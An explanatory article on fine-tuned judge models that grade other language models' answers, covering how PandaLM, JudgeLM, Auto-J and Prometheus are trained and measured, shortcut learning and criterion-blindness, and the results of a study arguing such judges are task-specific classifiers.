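# Are fine-tuned judge models general evaluators or task-specific classifiers?

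## What is a fine-tuned judge, and how is it trained and tested?

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. For example, it can take a question and two answers and output which answer is better or that they tie. Developers use these verdicts to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several drafts, and as the reward signal when they train new models. Some judges, called prompted judges, are general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that are instructed to judge through a prompt. A fine-tuned judge is a model, usually a much smaller one, that developers have trained further on examples of judgments.

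Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argued that this further training produces a task-specific classifier, a model that maps one kind of input to the labels in its training set and ignores changes to the task. A small general evaluator would instead judge by whatever criterion and format it was given. A lab that gave a task-specific classifier a new grading standard would keep getting verdicts for the old task, with no outward sign that anything was wrong.

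### Why people train small judges

Open-ended answers are hard to score automatically. Older metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, so they can score a wrong answer above a correct one, even on a simple question. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question about how many albums a band with two albums would have made if it had made two more. One answer was "4", and the other broke off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". BLEU, a standard overlap metric, gave the correct answer 0.00 and the fragment 0.52, because the fragment repeats words from the reference. The paper's judge model gave the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

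Human graders would also get this right, but they are slow and expensive. By 2023 the usual substitute was to prompt GPT-4. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes three drawbacks of doing so. Grading four model variants at four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost more than $2,000. The vendor could change the underlying model at any time, so the same test might give different scores a few months later. Every question and answer also went to an outside company, which raised privacy concerns. A small model run on one's own hardware avoids these problems, and it is fast. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre GPUs when it printed only scores, and in 50 minutes when it also wrote out its reasons.

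It is now less clear how much training improves a judge's accuracy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuned judges as often the preferred choice, because they match larger prompted models and resist common biases better. But *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that frontier models with no judge training are competitive with fine-tuned reward models, which output only a score for an answer. The arguments for fine-tuned judges based on cost, privacy and fixed weights don't depend on how much training improves accuracy.

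### Training a judge, step by step

Huang and colleagues describe a typical recipe of three steps: collect data, fix a prompt template, fine-tune.

The training data consist of questions, answers and verdicts. The questions mostly come from public collections of chatbot instructions, and a handful of models answer them. The verdicts cost the most to collect. Humans can supply them, but most builders have bought them from a stronger model, called the teacher. Zhu and colleagues, for example, spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments. Because a teacher's verdicts can be unreliable, builders filter them. In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) discarded the answer pairs for which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

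The template is a fixed text with slots for the question and the answers. It determines the judging format and whether the judge is given a criterion. In the pairwise format, which is the most common, the judge chooses between two answers. In the pointwise format it scores one answer, and in the listwise format it ranks several. The table shows one training example for each of the two main formats. The pairwise example comes from PandaLM's training data. The pointwise example follows the layout of Prometheus and paraphrases a question from its training set, but the answer, rubric and score are illustrative.

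| | Pairwise (PandaLM) | Pointwise (Prometheus layout) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Find an example of qualitative data | A city planner wants a novel answer to congestion and bad air in a growing city |
| Answers to judge | 1: customer feedback; 2: a customer review | Widen the main roads and add a bus lane |
| Criterion in the input | None | "Is the proposal original?", with a description of each score from 1 to 5 |
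| Reference answer in the input | None | An answer that deserves a 5 |
| Target output | "Tie", then a one-sentence reason, then a reference answer | Written feedback, then the score 2 |

PandaLM prints its verdict before its reason, so the reason cannot influence the verdict, whereas Prometheus writes its feedback first.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights so that the model reproduces the target output. If $x$ is the filled-in template and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens (word pieces) of the target, training minimises

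$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which makes each token of the target more probable given everything before it. Such runs are short. JudgeLM passed over its data three times, and Auto-J, the judge that Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) present in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, needed only 675 weight updates. Note that nothing in the formula refers to quality. Any feature of the input that predicts the label will bring the loss down, whether or not it has much to do with a good answer.

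In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example outputs. When the correct verdicts are already known, judge builders sample judgments from a teacher model and keep only those that reach the correct verdict, as Singh and colleagues describe.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the teacher's wrong judgments. Each training example pairs a right judgment with a wrong one on the same input, and training raises the probability of the right one relative to the wrong one.

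In reinforcement learning (RL), the judge writes its own judgments instead of learning from the teacher's text, and it is rewarded when its verdict is correct. The training data therefore need to contain only inputs and correct verdicts, and they do not specify how the judge should reason.

### Two ways to read out a verdict

A language model's final layer turns its last internal state, a vector of a few thousand numbers, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A judge can keep that layer and give its verdict as text, such as "Tie" or two scores, which a script then extracts. All four early judges described below work this way.

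The alternative is to replace the vocabulary layer with a new one that starts from random weights and has three outputs, for win, lose and tie, or a single output for a pointwise score. A judge built this way can output only a verdict, with no explanation, so it is a classifier by construction. Huang and colleagues trained the same base model both ways, with the same prompts and settings, to test whether the ability to write text affects the verdicts.

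A model asked to give its verdict as text may not give one. Zhu and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot of the time, failed to output a pair of scores on 77% of their test questions before any judge training. After training, the failures disappeared. Wang and colleagues had the same trouble with LLaMA, so they compared the probabilities it gave to fixed phrases such as "Response 1 is better". Part of what fine-tuning achieved in 2023 was therefore to make models follow the output format, which is less than teaching them to judge.

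### The measures

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. Some papers call it agreement, particularly when the labels come from GPT-4. It can mislead when one verdict is more common than the others, and for that reason papers often add F1. For a given verdict, let TP be the cases where the judge gives it correctly, FP the cases where the judge gives it wrongly, and FN the cases where the judge should have given it and did not. Then

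$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

and with three possible verdicts one can average the three values.

PandaLM's test set shows why it is useful to average F1 across the verdicts. Of its 999 pairs, human graders preferred the first answer in 422 and the second in 472, and called 105 ties. A judge that always chose the second answer would have an accuracy of 47.25%, but its F1 would be 0.64 for "second" and zero for the other two verdicts, an average of 0.21. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of their judge on bare verdicts, without reasons or reference answers, and it had the same accuracy of 47.25%. The full version reached 59.3%.

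For pointwise scores the usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores $a_i$ and the reference scores $b_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. A constant offset doesn't affect it, so a judge that always scores one point too high still gets a perfect 1.

Pairwise judges also tend to favour answers in a certain position, often the first. Singh and colleagues control for this by measuring consistent accuracy, where the judge sees each pair in both orders and the pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are right. When every pair has a winner, random guessing gives 50% accuracy but 25% consistent accuracy, and always picking the first answer gives zero consistent accuracy. Consistency alone is a weaker measure because it requires only the same verdict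 in both orders, even if that verdict is wrong. Even GPT-4 kept its verdict on only 85.8% of JudgeLM's validation pairs.

### The first generation

Four fine-tuned judges from 2023 set the pattern for later ones, and Huang and colleagues based their argument on these four. Their base models are now several generations old, so they are outdated as tools.

| Judge | Base model | Training data | Source of labels | Format | What its authors claimed |
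|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | LLaMA, 7B and 70B | 300,000 pairs, answers from five models | GPT-3.5 | Pairwise: win, lose, tie | The 7B version is comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70B version better |
| JudgeLM | Vicuna, 7B to 33B | 100,000 questions, answers from 11 models | GPT-4 | Pairwise: a score from 1 to 10 for each answer | Over 90% agreement with GPT-4 |
| Auto-J | Llama-2-chat, 13B | 3,436 pairs and 960 single answers | GPT-4, with a human check on the pairs | Pairwise and pointwise | Best open judge in 58 scenarios, ahead of ChatGPT and Claude 2 |
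| Prometheus | Llama-2-chat, 7B and 13B | 100,000 answers, 1,000 rubrics | GPT-4 | Pointwise: 1 to 5 | On par with GPT-4 when given a rubric and a reference answer |

(7B stands for 7 billion parameters, and so on.)

PandaLM had the modest purpose of choosing between training settings for small chatbots, and the five models whose answers it compared were all about the same size. The word "comparable" somewhat overstates the performance of its 7B version, which reached 59.3% accuracy, against 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. The 70B version slightly outperformed GPT-4, at 66.9%.

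Only the largest JudgeLM model reached 90% agreement; the 7B version reached between 81% and 84% with the full training data. Zhu and colleagues said that 90% exceeds the agreement between humans, but the 82% human figure they cite comes from a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough.

Auto-J had the broadest design, with real user queries in 58 scenarios (email writing, planning, code and so on) and 332 hand-written criteria. GPT-4 was given the criteria when it judged the pairs, but Li and colleagues left them out of Auto-J's input because judges trained with them there often just paraphrased them. Auto-J had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's judgments instead. Li and colleagues also dropped every pair on which GPT-4 disagreed with an existing human label. The judgments Auto-J trained on are GPT-4's, although Huang and colleagues list its labels as human. On its own test,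 Auto-J agreed with human graders 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.7% for ChatGPT and 61.9% for GPT-4.

Prometheus is the only one of the four whose training inputs contain a written rubric. Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote questions to suit the rubrics. For each question it wrote five answers, one meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, so the label was set before the answer was written. On 45 test items, Prometheus correlated with human graders at 0.897, against 0.882 for GPT-4, a gap too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size.

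### Why an in-domain test flatters a judge

Much of the evidence for these claims comes from in-domain tests, which the builders made in the same way as the training data. JudgeLM's validation set covers the same 19 question categories as its training set, and the same teacher model labeled both. PandaLM's test is more independent because it uses new questions and human labels, but its answers come from the same five models as those in the training data.

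Such a test cannot catch a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label without being what the label measures. If the teacher tends to rate longer answers higher, a judge that has learned only to favour length will do well in training, and equally well on a test whose labels come from the same teacher. Human labels remove that particular problem, but if one of the five answering models is usually the best, a judge can still score well just by recognising that model's style.

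Prometheus gives the clearest numbers. On its home test the 13B version correlated with the labels at 0.86, ahead of GPT-4's 0.74. Kim and colleagues are frank about the reason: after training on such data "it's natural to beat GPT-4 on a similar distribution test set". On three outside tests the figure was about 0.47. They also trained a 7B version that never saw a rubric, and it still reached 0.837 on home questions with familiar rubrics, against 0.860 for the normal 7B version. A test that is supposed to measure how well a judge applies a rubric barely noticed that the rubric was missing. (With new rubrics the loss was larger, from 0.847 to 0.745.)

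Narrow training doesn't explain all of the fall from 0.86 to 0.47. Llama-2-chat-13B, the model Prometheus started from, also did worse on the outside tests, dropping from about 0.44 to between −0.02 and 0.27. Prometheus gained 0.42 over this base model on its own test data and between 0.20 and 0.49 on the outside tests, so much of what it learned carried over. GPT-4 stayed ahead on all three outside tests, though its own scores were the labels there. It was also ahead when Huang and colleagues ran the four judges on one another's test sets.

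## What does it mean to call a judge a task-specific classifier?

Every judge is a classifier in a trivial sense. A judge that outputs "win", "lose" or "tie" sorts its inputs into three classes, whether it is a prompted GPT-4 or PandaLM. Any content in Huang and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned judges are task-specific classifiers must therefore come from the words "task-specific". They published the study in 2025 under a milder subtitle, "Fine-tuned Judge Model is not a General Substitute for GPT-4", though the abstract keeps the stronger claim. The subtitle would also be true of a small judge that was simply worse than GPT-4 at everything.

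### The verdict as a function

One way to make the claim precise is to write the verdict as a function of everything in the judge's input:

$$v = J(q, a, c, f),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer or answers, $c$ the criterion and $f$ the judging format. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use a similar notation with an item and a criterion, and Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, define a score that depends on a written principle, a prompt and a response. Neither notation has a slot for the format, which matters here because a judge might handle new criteria well and new formats badly.

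For a general evaluator, $J$ stays close to the correct verdict as all four inputs vary, including criteria and formats absent from its training. For a task-specific classifier there is some function $g$ of the question and answers alone such that

$$J(q, a, c, f) = g(q, a)$$

whatever the criterion and format. Real judges will fall somewhere between the two. Note that the definition is silent on how good $g$ is. A judge could be excellent at spotting factual errors and still be a task-specific classifier, if it went on spotting factual errors when the prompt asked which answer was funnier.

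### Why a constant criterion gives no training signal

Suppose that every training example has the same criterion $c_0$ and the same format $f_0$. (PandaLM's template has no criterion at all, which comes to the same thing.) Take a perfect general evaluator $J_1$ and build a second judge from it:

$$J_2(q, a, c, f) = J_1(q, a, c_0, f_0).$$

$J_2$ ignores the criterion and format in its input and always judges by $c_0$ in $f_0$. The two judges give identical outputs on every training example, so they have the same loss. They also get the same score on any in-domain test, because that test uses $c_0$ and $f_0$ too.

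D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random seed, then determine which model it returns. They found that models with equal held-out scores could behave very differently on new kinds of input.

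Training on a constant criterion doesn't push a judge to keep using the criterion or to stop using it. Most judges start out able to follow instructions, and that ability might survive a short training run. So the argument means that a judge could become narrow without anyone noticing from its loss or in-domain score, but whether judges do become narrow has to be tested.

Varying the criterion is the obvious remedy, but it works only if the criterion changes which verdict is right. With the usual log loss, one can say how much a judge stands to gain from reading it. The lowest expected loss for a judge that uses the question, answers and criterion is the conditional entropy $H(V \mid Q, A, C)$, the uncertainty about the verdict that remains given all three. For a judge that ignores the criterion it is $H(V \mid Q, A)$. The difference is

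$$I(V; C \mid Q, A) = H(V \mid Q, A) - H(V \mid Q, A, C),$$

which is zero when the criterion is constant. It is also close to zero when the criteria vary but the same answer would win under almost any of them.

This second case occurs in practice. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) tested Prometheus-2, a successor to Prometheus, on Preference Bench. This test resembles the judge's training data and contains 1,998 answer pairs, each with a criterion. Prometheus-2 scored 95.1% with the criteria and 95.0% without them.

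Pitis and colleagues built data that avoid the problem. Each pair of answers appears twice, with two criteria that favor different answers. In one example, the task is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers vitamin C and the dish's Canadian origins, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first should win if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the second should win if it is economic impact. Without a criterion there is no right answer, and all nine models they tested scored between 49% and 53%. Prometheus-2 rose from 50% to 80% once it had the criterion, so it could already use criteria, but Preference Bench didn't require it to.

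### Shortcut learning

Well before anyone trained judges, researchers were finding models that passed a benchmark by using the wrong rule. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test in which a model is given a claim and a reason and must pick which of two statements links them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct option is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

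BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% on this test in its best run, three points below untrained humans. Niven and Kao then trained it on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason, and it still reached 71%. Part of the explanation was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items. In those items, the statement containing it was right 61% of the time.

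To fix this, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. Any word that pointed to the right statement in the original then pointed to the wrong one in the copy. BERT's best run fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Criterion reversal tests a judge in much the same way, by keeping the answers fixed and reversing the standard for judging them.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that succeed on data like the training data but fail on data that differ from it in some systematic way. In one example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so it did well on new pictures with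 the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all pass the original test, and only a test that breaks the pattern can distinguish them.

On this account, Huang and colleagues are not quite right to describe fine-tuned judges as "overfitted to the training data". An overfitted model does badly on new examples of the same kind, but these judges do well on them. Geirhos and colleagues would say that these judges have generalised, but in a direction nobody intended.

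They also propose a rule against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score equally well. The rule seems reasonable in putting the burden of proof on a builder who reports a high in-domain score, but it isn't evidence that the builder's judge uses a shortcut.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from the kind of problem that a constant criterion creates. One of their examples of a shortcut is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped to predict the labels, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. Similarly, a judge whose teacher favours long answers scores better by favouring them too, and more labels from that teacher would not correct this. When a criterion is constant across the training data, the data don't determine whether the judge learns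 to apply it, but adding examples in which the criterion decides the verdict would fix that.

Real label sets contain usable shortcuts. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors based only on the surface form of two answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public sets. The curators of one of these sets, RewardBench, tried to remove the advantage of length by making sure the preferred answer was never the longer one. This overcorrected, so picking the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs.

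### Three claims under one name

People who call a judge a task-specific classifier may mean that it is format-bound, criterion-blind, or reliant on shortcuts. A judge can have any of these faults without the others.

A format-bound judge fails when the form of the task changes, even if the meaning stays the same. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge trained by SFT to answer yes-or-no questions about single images. It scored 49% when it had to choose the safer of two images, while an off-the-shelf model without this training scored 73%. Such a judge might still follow any criterion presented in the familiar template.

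A criterion-blind judge gives the same verdict whatever standard the prompt sets. It may still evaluate both answers thoroughly and well, but it evaluates them for accuracy even when the prompt specifies another criterion.

A judge that relies on shortcuts judges by surface features even when it applies its usual criterion. It isn't necessarily criterion-blind, since it could pick the longer answer when asked for detail and the one with more technical terms when asked for expertise. This fault is not specific to fine-tuning either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports it in prompted judges, including GPT-4o and Claude, after adding irrelevant metadata to answers without changing their text.

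To test whether a judge is blind to part of its input, one has to change that part, because deleting it shows only whether the judge can do without it on that test. Prometheus-2 has already shown the weakness of deletion tests, and *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) gives another example. Reward models for mathematics were nearly as good at picking solutions when the question was missing, which suggests they ignored it. But supplying the wrong question reduced their performance more than any other change did.

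A judge can also be weak without being narrow. A weak general evaluator follows the criterion and the format but makes many mistakes, so a low score on a new test does not by itself show that a judge is narrow. The evidence for narrowness is good verdicts on the familiar task and bad ones on a task that should be about equally hard.

### A worked example

A judge must choose the more accurate answer in each of 100 pairs. There are no ties, and in 90 pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one. If the judge always picks the longer answer, it gets 90 pairs right. If the criterion is then reversed to "choose the less accurate answer", the correct verdict flips in every pair, but the judge still picks the longer answer and gets only 10 right.

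A good general evaluator might score 90 both times, and a weak one 60 both times. On the original criterion alone, the length rule looks as good as the good evaluator and far better than the weak one. The table adds a judge that flips a coin and a modified length rule that picks the shorter answer whenever the criterion contains the word "less". For the two general evaluators and the coin, the last two columns assume that mistakes under one criterion are independent of mistakes under the other.

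| Judge | Correct, original criterion | Correct, reversed criterion | Verdicts that flip | Pairs correct under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good general evaluator | 90 | 90 | 82 | 81 |
| Weak general evaluator | 60 | 60 | 52 | 36 |
| Coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Length rule that reacts to "less" | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

The score of 10 after reversal shows that the judge ignores the criterion, not that it relies on length. Any judge that ignores the criterion and scores $p$ out of 100 before a strict reversal will score $100 - p$ after it, even if it reads the answers carefully. The length shortcut can be detected from the 10 pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate. Under the original criterion, both length rules get all 10 wrong, whereas the good evaluator should get about nine right. One reversed wording is a weak test by itself, because the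 rule that reacts to "less" passes it perfectly.

Some experiments report only the share of verdicts that flip. On that measure the weak evaluator, at 52, is almost indistinguishable from the coin, at 50. The reason is that under a strict reversal a verdict flips when the judge is right both times and also when it is wrong both times. If $F$ is the share of flipped verdicts and $B$ the share of pairs that the judge gets right under both criteria, its average accuracy over the two criteria is

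$$\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = B + \frac{1 - F}{2}, \qquad 0 \le B \le F.$$

A low flip share therefore forces the average accuracy close to 50%, but a high one barely constrains it. At $F = 1$, the judge could be right every time or wrong every time.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports criterion reversal this way, with a flip share of 16.8% for a prompted 7B judge on one set of answers. If every reversed criterion reversed the right verdict, that judge's average accuracy was between 42% and 58%. A flip share this low is damning without further information, but a figure of 60% would have been hard to interpret.

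A flip share also needs a control, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criterion fixed and reversed only the number scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. On a set of summaries, after the scores were converted back, Gemma-4-31B agreed with its original scores 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 82%. When the same prompt was run twice, Gemma agreed with itself 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4, although the two judges looked equally robust without the control.

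Chen and colleagues use two useless judges to show why stability and sensitivity must be tested together. One never changes its verdict, so it is perfectly stable, and the other changes its verdict after any edit, so it is perfectly sensitive. They edit the text under judgment and keep the criterion fixed, but the same reasoning applies to criterion reversal. It needs a companion test that rewords the criterion without changing its meaning, which should leave the verdict unchanged. Stability alone is not reassuring either, since the seven judges they tested kept their verdicts after about 95% of harmless edits but changed them after only 32% of edits that should have mattered.

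### What each hypothesis predicts

Singh and colleagues run two further tests that keep the criterion and format fixed but change the material. One uses questions absent from training, and the other uses answers from models newer or older than those used for the training data. A drop in accuracy here is the hardest result to interpret, because answers from newer models may be harder for any judge to tell apart. The same-base control helps by giving the same test to a prompted version of the model the judge was trained from. If both do worse by a similar amount, the test is probably just harder, but if only the fine-tuned judge does worse, training is the likelier cause.

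The table shows each fault on its own, but a judge with several faults would fail several tests. The judge that Huang and colleagues describe would be at least format-bound and criterion-blind.

| Hypothesis | In-domain test | New format, same criterion | Criterion reversal | Pairs where the shortcut favours the worse answer | New questions, or answers from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
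| Good general evaluator | High | High | High under both criteria | High | High, unless the material is much harder |
| Weak general evaluator | Mediocre | Mediocre | Mediocre under both | Mediocre | Mediocre |
| Format-bound | High | Near chance, or no usable verdict | High under both, in the familiar template | High | High |
| Criterion-blind | High | High | High, then low by the same margin | High | High |
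| Relies on a shortcut | High, if the shortcut predicts the labels | High, if the shortcut still applies | Low after reversal, unless the rule changes with the criterion | Low | Falls if the shortcut stops predicting quality |

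## What did the study that first made the claim find?

In March 2024, Huang and colleagues posted the first version of their study with the subtitle "Fine-tuned Judge Models are Task-specific Classifiers". The version published in Findings of ACL in July 2025 has a subtitle that makes a weaker claim, that a fine-tuned judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4. Almost all their results support the weaker claim. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4 was more accurate than every fine-tuned judge on every test except the one that Prometheus's developers had made for that judge.

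The evidence for the stronger claim is more mixed. One of the four judges was clearly tied to its judging format, and two ignored an instruction to reason before scoring. But models not fine-tuned as judges also got several of the low scores that the study attributes to fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues used the published weights of JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus and changed each judge's prompt as little as possible to fit each new test. They compared the judges with GPT-3.5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4. For some tests, the published version of the paper adds the large open model DeepSeek-V3 and a model listed as GPT-4-mini.

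### Four judges on one another's tests

Each judge came with its own test set, so Huang and colleagues ran every judge on all four. In three of the sets the judge chooses between two answers, and in Prometheus's it gives a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for the pairwise sets and the Pearson correlation for Prometheus's.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
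|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 (home) | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 (home) | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 (home) | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 (home) |
| Prometheus-13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.73 |
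| GPT-4-mini | 79.2 | 76.6 | 57.4 | 0.71 |

The clearest result came from Prometheus, which was built to grade one answer at a time. When the prompt showed it two answers and asked for two scores, it reached the right verdict on 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, worse than guessing at random among win, lose and tie. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2%. On Auto-J's test, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, higher than that of JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5.

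The questions and answers were the same in both runs, so the format must explain the difference. Prometheus could tell good answers from bad ones on unfamiliar material, but mostly failed when it was given both answers together. Even the higher figures may understate its ability, because whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often produce ties, and a tie counts as an error whenever the label names a winner. Huang and colleagues do not report how many failures in the joint format were wrong choices and how many were unusable outputs.

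JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare pairs of answers, also had to score single answers. Their scores correlated with the labels at about 0.4, well below GPT-3.5's 0.64. Llama-2-chat-13B, with no judge training, reached about 0.44 on the same test. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that pairwise training may have failed to improve single-answer scoring rather than made it worse.

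Auto-J was the only one of the four trained on both formats, and it did reasonably well in both. On Prometheus's test, it scored slightly below GPT-3.5 with familiar rubrics (0.61 against 0.64) and slightly above it with new ones (0.59 against 0.56).

Zhu and colleagues had already found a milder form of this problem while building JudgeLM. They trained one 7B judge on 3,500 examples with reference answers and another on examples without them. When the test prompts included references, the first judge agreed with GPT-4 on 80.2% of pairs and the second on 73.1%. The second judge was also more than twice as biased towards whichever answer came first. Zhu and colleagues called this format bias and largely removed it by training on a mix of both kinds of example. The mixed judge reached 80.4% with references and 76.9% without, slightly better than either specialist in its own format. So at least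 this kind of format dependence came from uniform training data.

### Moving between pairwise tests

Huang and colleagues write that each of the four judges did best on the scheme it was trained on, and that performance drops "by a large margin" on other schemes. This is true of Prometheus. But JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J can all compare two answers, and their performance often fell only modestly when they were moved among the three pairwise tests.

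On PandaLM's own test, Auto-J scored 72.2% and PandaLM 69.0%, a difference of 32 pairs out of 999. JudgeLM was eight pairs behind PandaLM but had a higher F1 (65.2 against 61.0). A gap of 32 pairs is near the limit of what sampling error could produce, so Auto-J may not be better than PandaLM on this test. But the results do show that PandaLM had no large advantage on it.

The earlier papers support the same conclusion, although their numbers differ. Wang and colleagues reported 59.3% for PandaLM-7B on this test. Huang and colleagues measured nearly ten points more and do not explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues measured 65.1% for JudgeLM-7B, so by the builders' own figures, JudgeLM beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test by almost six points.

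The source of the labels probably explains part of this pattern. PandaLM's test has human labels, so PandaLM gained less from being tested on its own benchmark. On JudgeLM's test, a judge trained on other data must match GPT-4's preferences to do well. PandaLM scored 16 points below JudgeLM there, but Auto-J, which had learned from GPT-4, was fewer than five points behind.

GPT-3.5 is a useful baseline because it is a general model with no advantage on any of the three tests. When each of the three pairwise judges was run on the other two judges' tests, it was more accurate than GPT-3.5 in four of the six cases. Both exceptions were PandaLM. This doesn't fit well with the study's statement that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consistently do better across schemes. The statement is true of GPT-4, and the published version adds support with results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini, which were also steady across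 all four tests. However, the 7B JudgeLM was more accurate than both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-mini on its own test.

### Conversations with more than one turn

Huang and colleagues also tested the judges on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Accuracy was 48.7% for JudgeLM, 51.7% for Auto-J, 53.2% for Prometheus and 55.2% for PandaLM, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues had listed multi-turn chat among the tasks JudgeLM generalises to, but it had the lowest accuracy of the four fine-tuned judges, along with the highest F1.

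Prometheus came second despite doing so badly on pairs, probably because its prompt for this test contained one conversation at a time, which is close to its usual format. The prompts for the other three judges contained two conversations side by side.

The gap of 12 to 18 points between these judges and GPT-4 is real, but its cause is unclear. The test's longer inputs and new layout may contribute, and the study gives no MT-Bench result for GPT-3.5 or for any small chat model without judge training. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that human graders agreed with one another on only 63% of MT-Bench items, so GPT-4 was about as close to the human labels as one could expect.

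### Polished answers to the wrong question

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar as a test that depends less on taste. It has 419 pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Two experts who had not curated the pairs judged a sample of 80 and agreed on 94% of them.

In 100 of the pairs, called Natural, the instructions and answers come from existing collections, which Zeng and colleagues cleaned up by hand. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer is supposed to look better than the right one. There are four ways of making them:

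- For Neighbor (134 pairs), they searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original. A weak model answered the original, and the wrong answer is a reply to the similar instruction from a stronger model or a human. If the instruction were to write a haiku about autumn, for example, the wrong answer might be an excellent limerick about autumn.
- For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it.
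- For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 directly wrote an attractive answer that was unhelpful or incorrect.
- For Manual (46 pairs), Zeng and colleagues wrote the pairs themselves.

The table shows the accuracies that Huang and colleagues report.

| Set | JudgeLM-7B | PandaLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 22.4 | 64.2 |
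| GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 17.4 | 76.6 |
| GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 32.6 | 75.0 |

Random guessing would score 50% on every set, and all four judges scored below that on every adversarial set. Some of the shortfall may come from ties, which always count as wrong here, but a score of 16.5% is hard to explain unless the judge was biased toward the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judges are "severely biased toward superficial quality". That seems right for these judges, and anyone who had used them to train a chatbot in 2023 would have risked rewarding polished answers over answers that did what the user asked.

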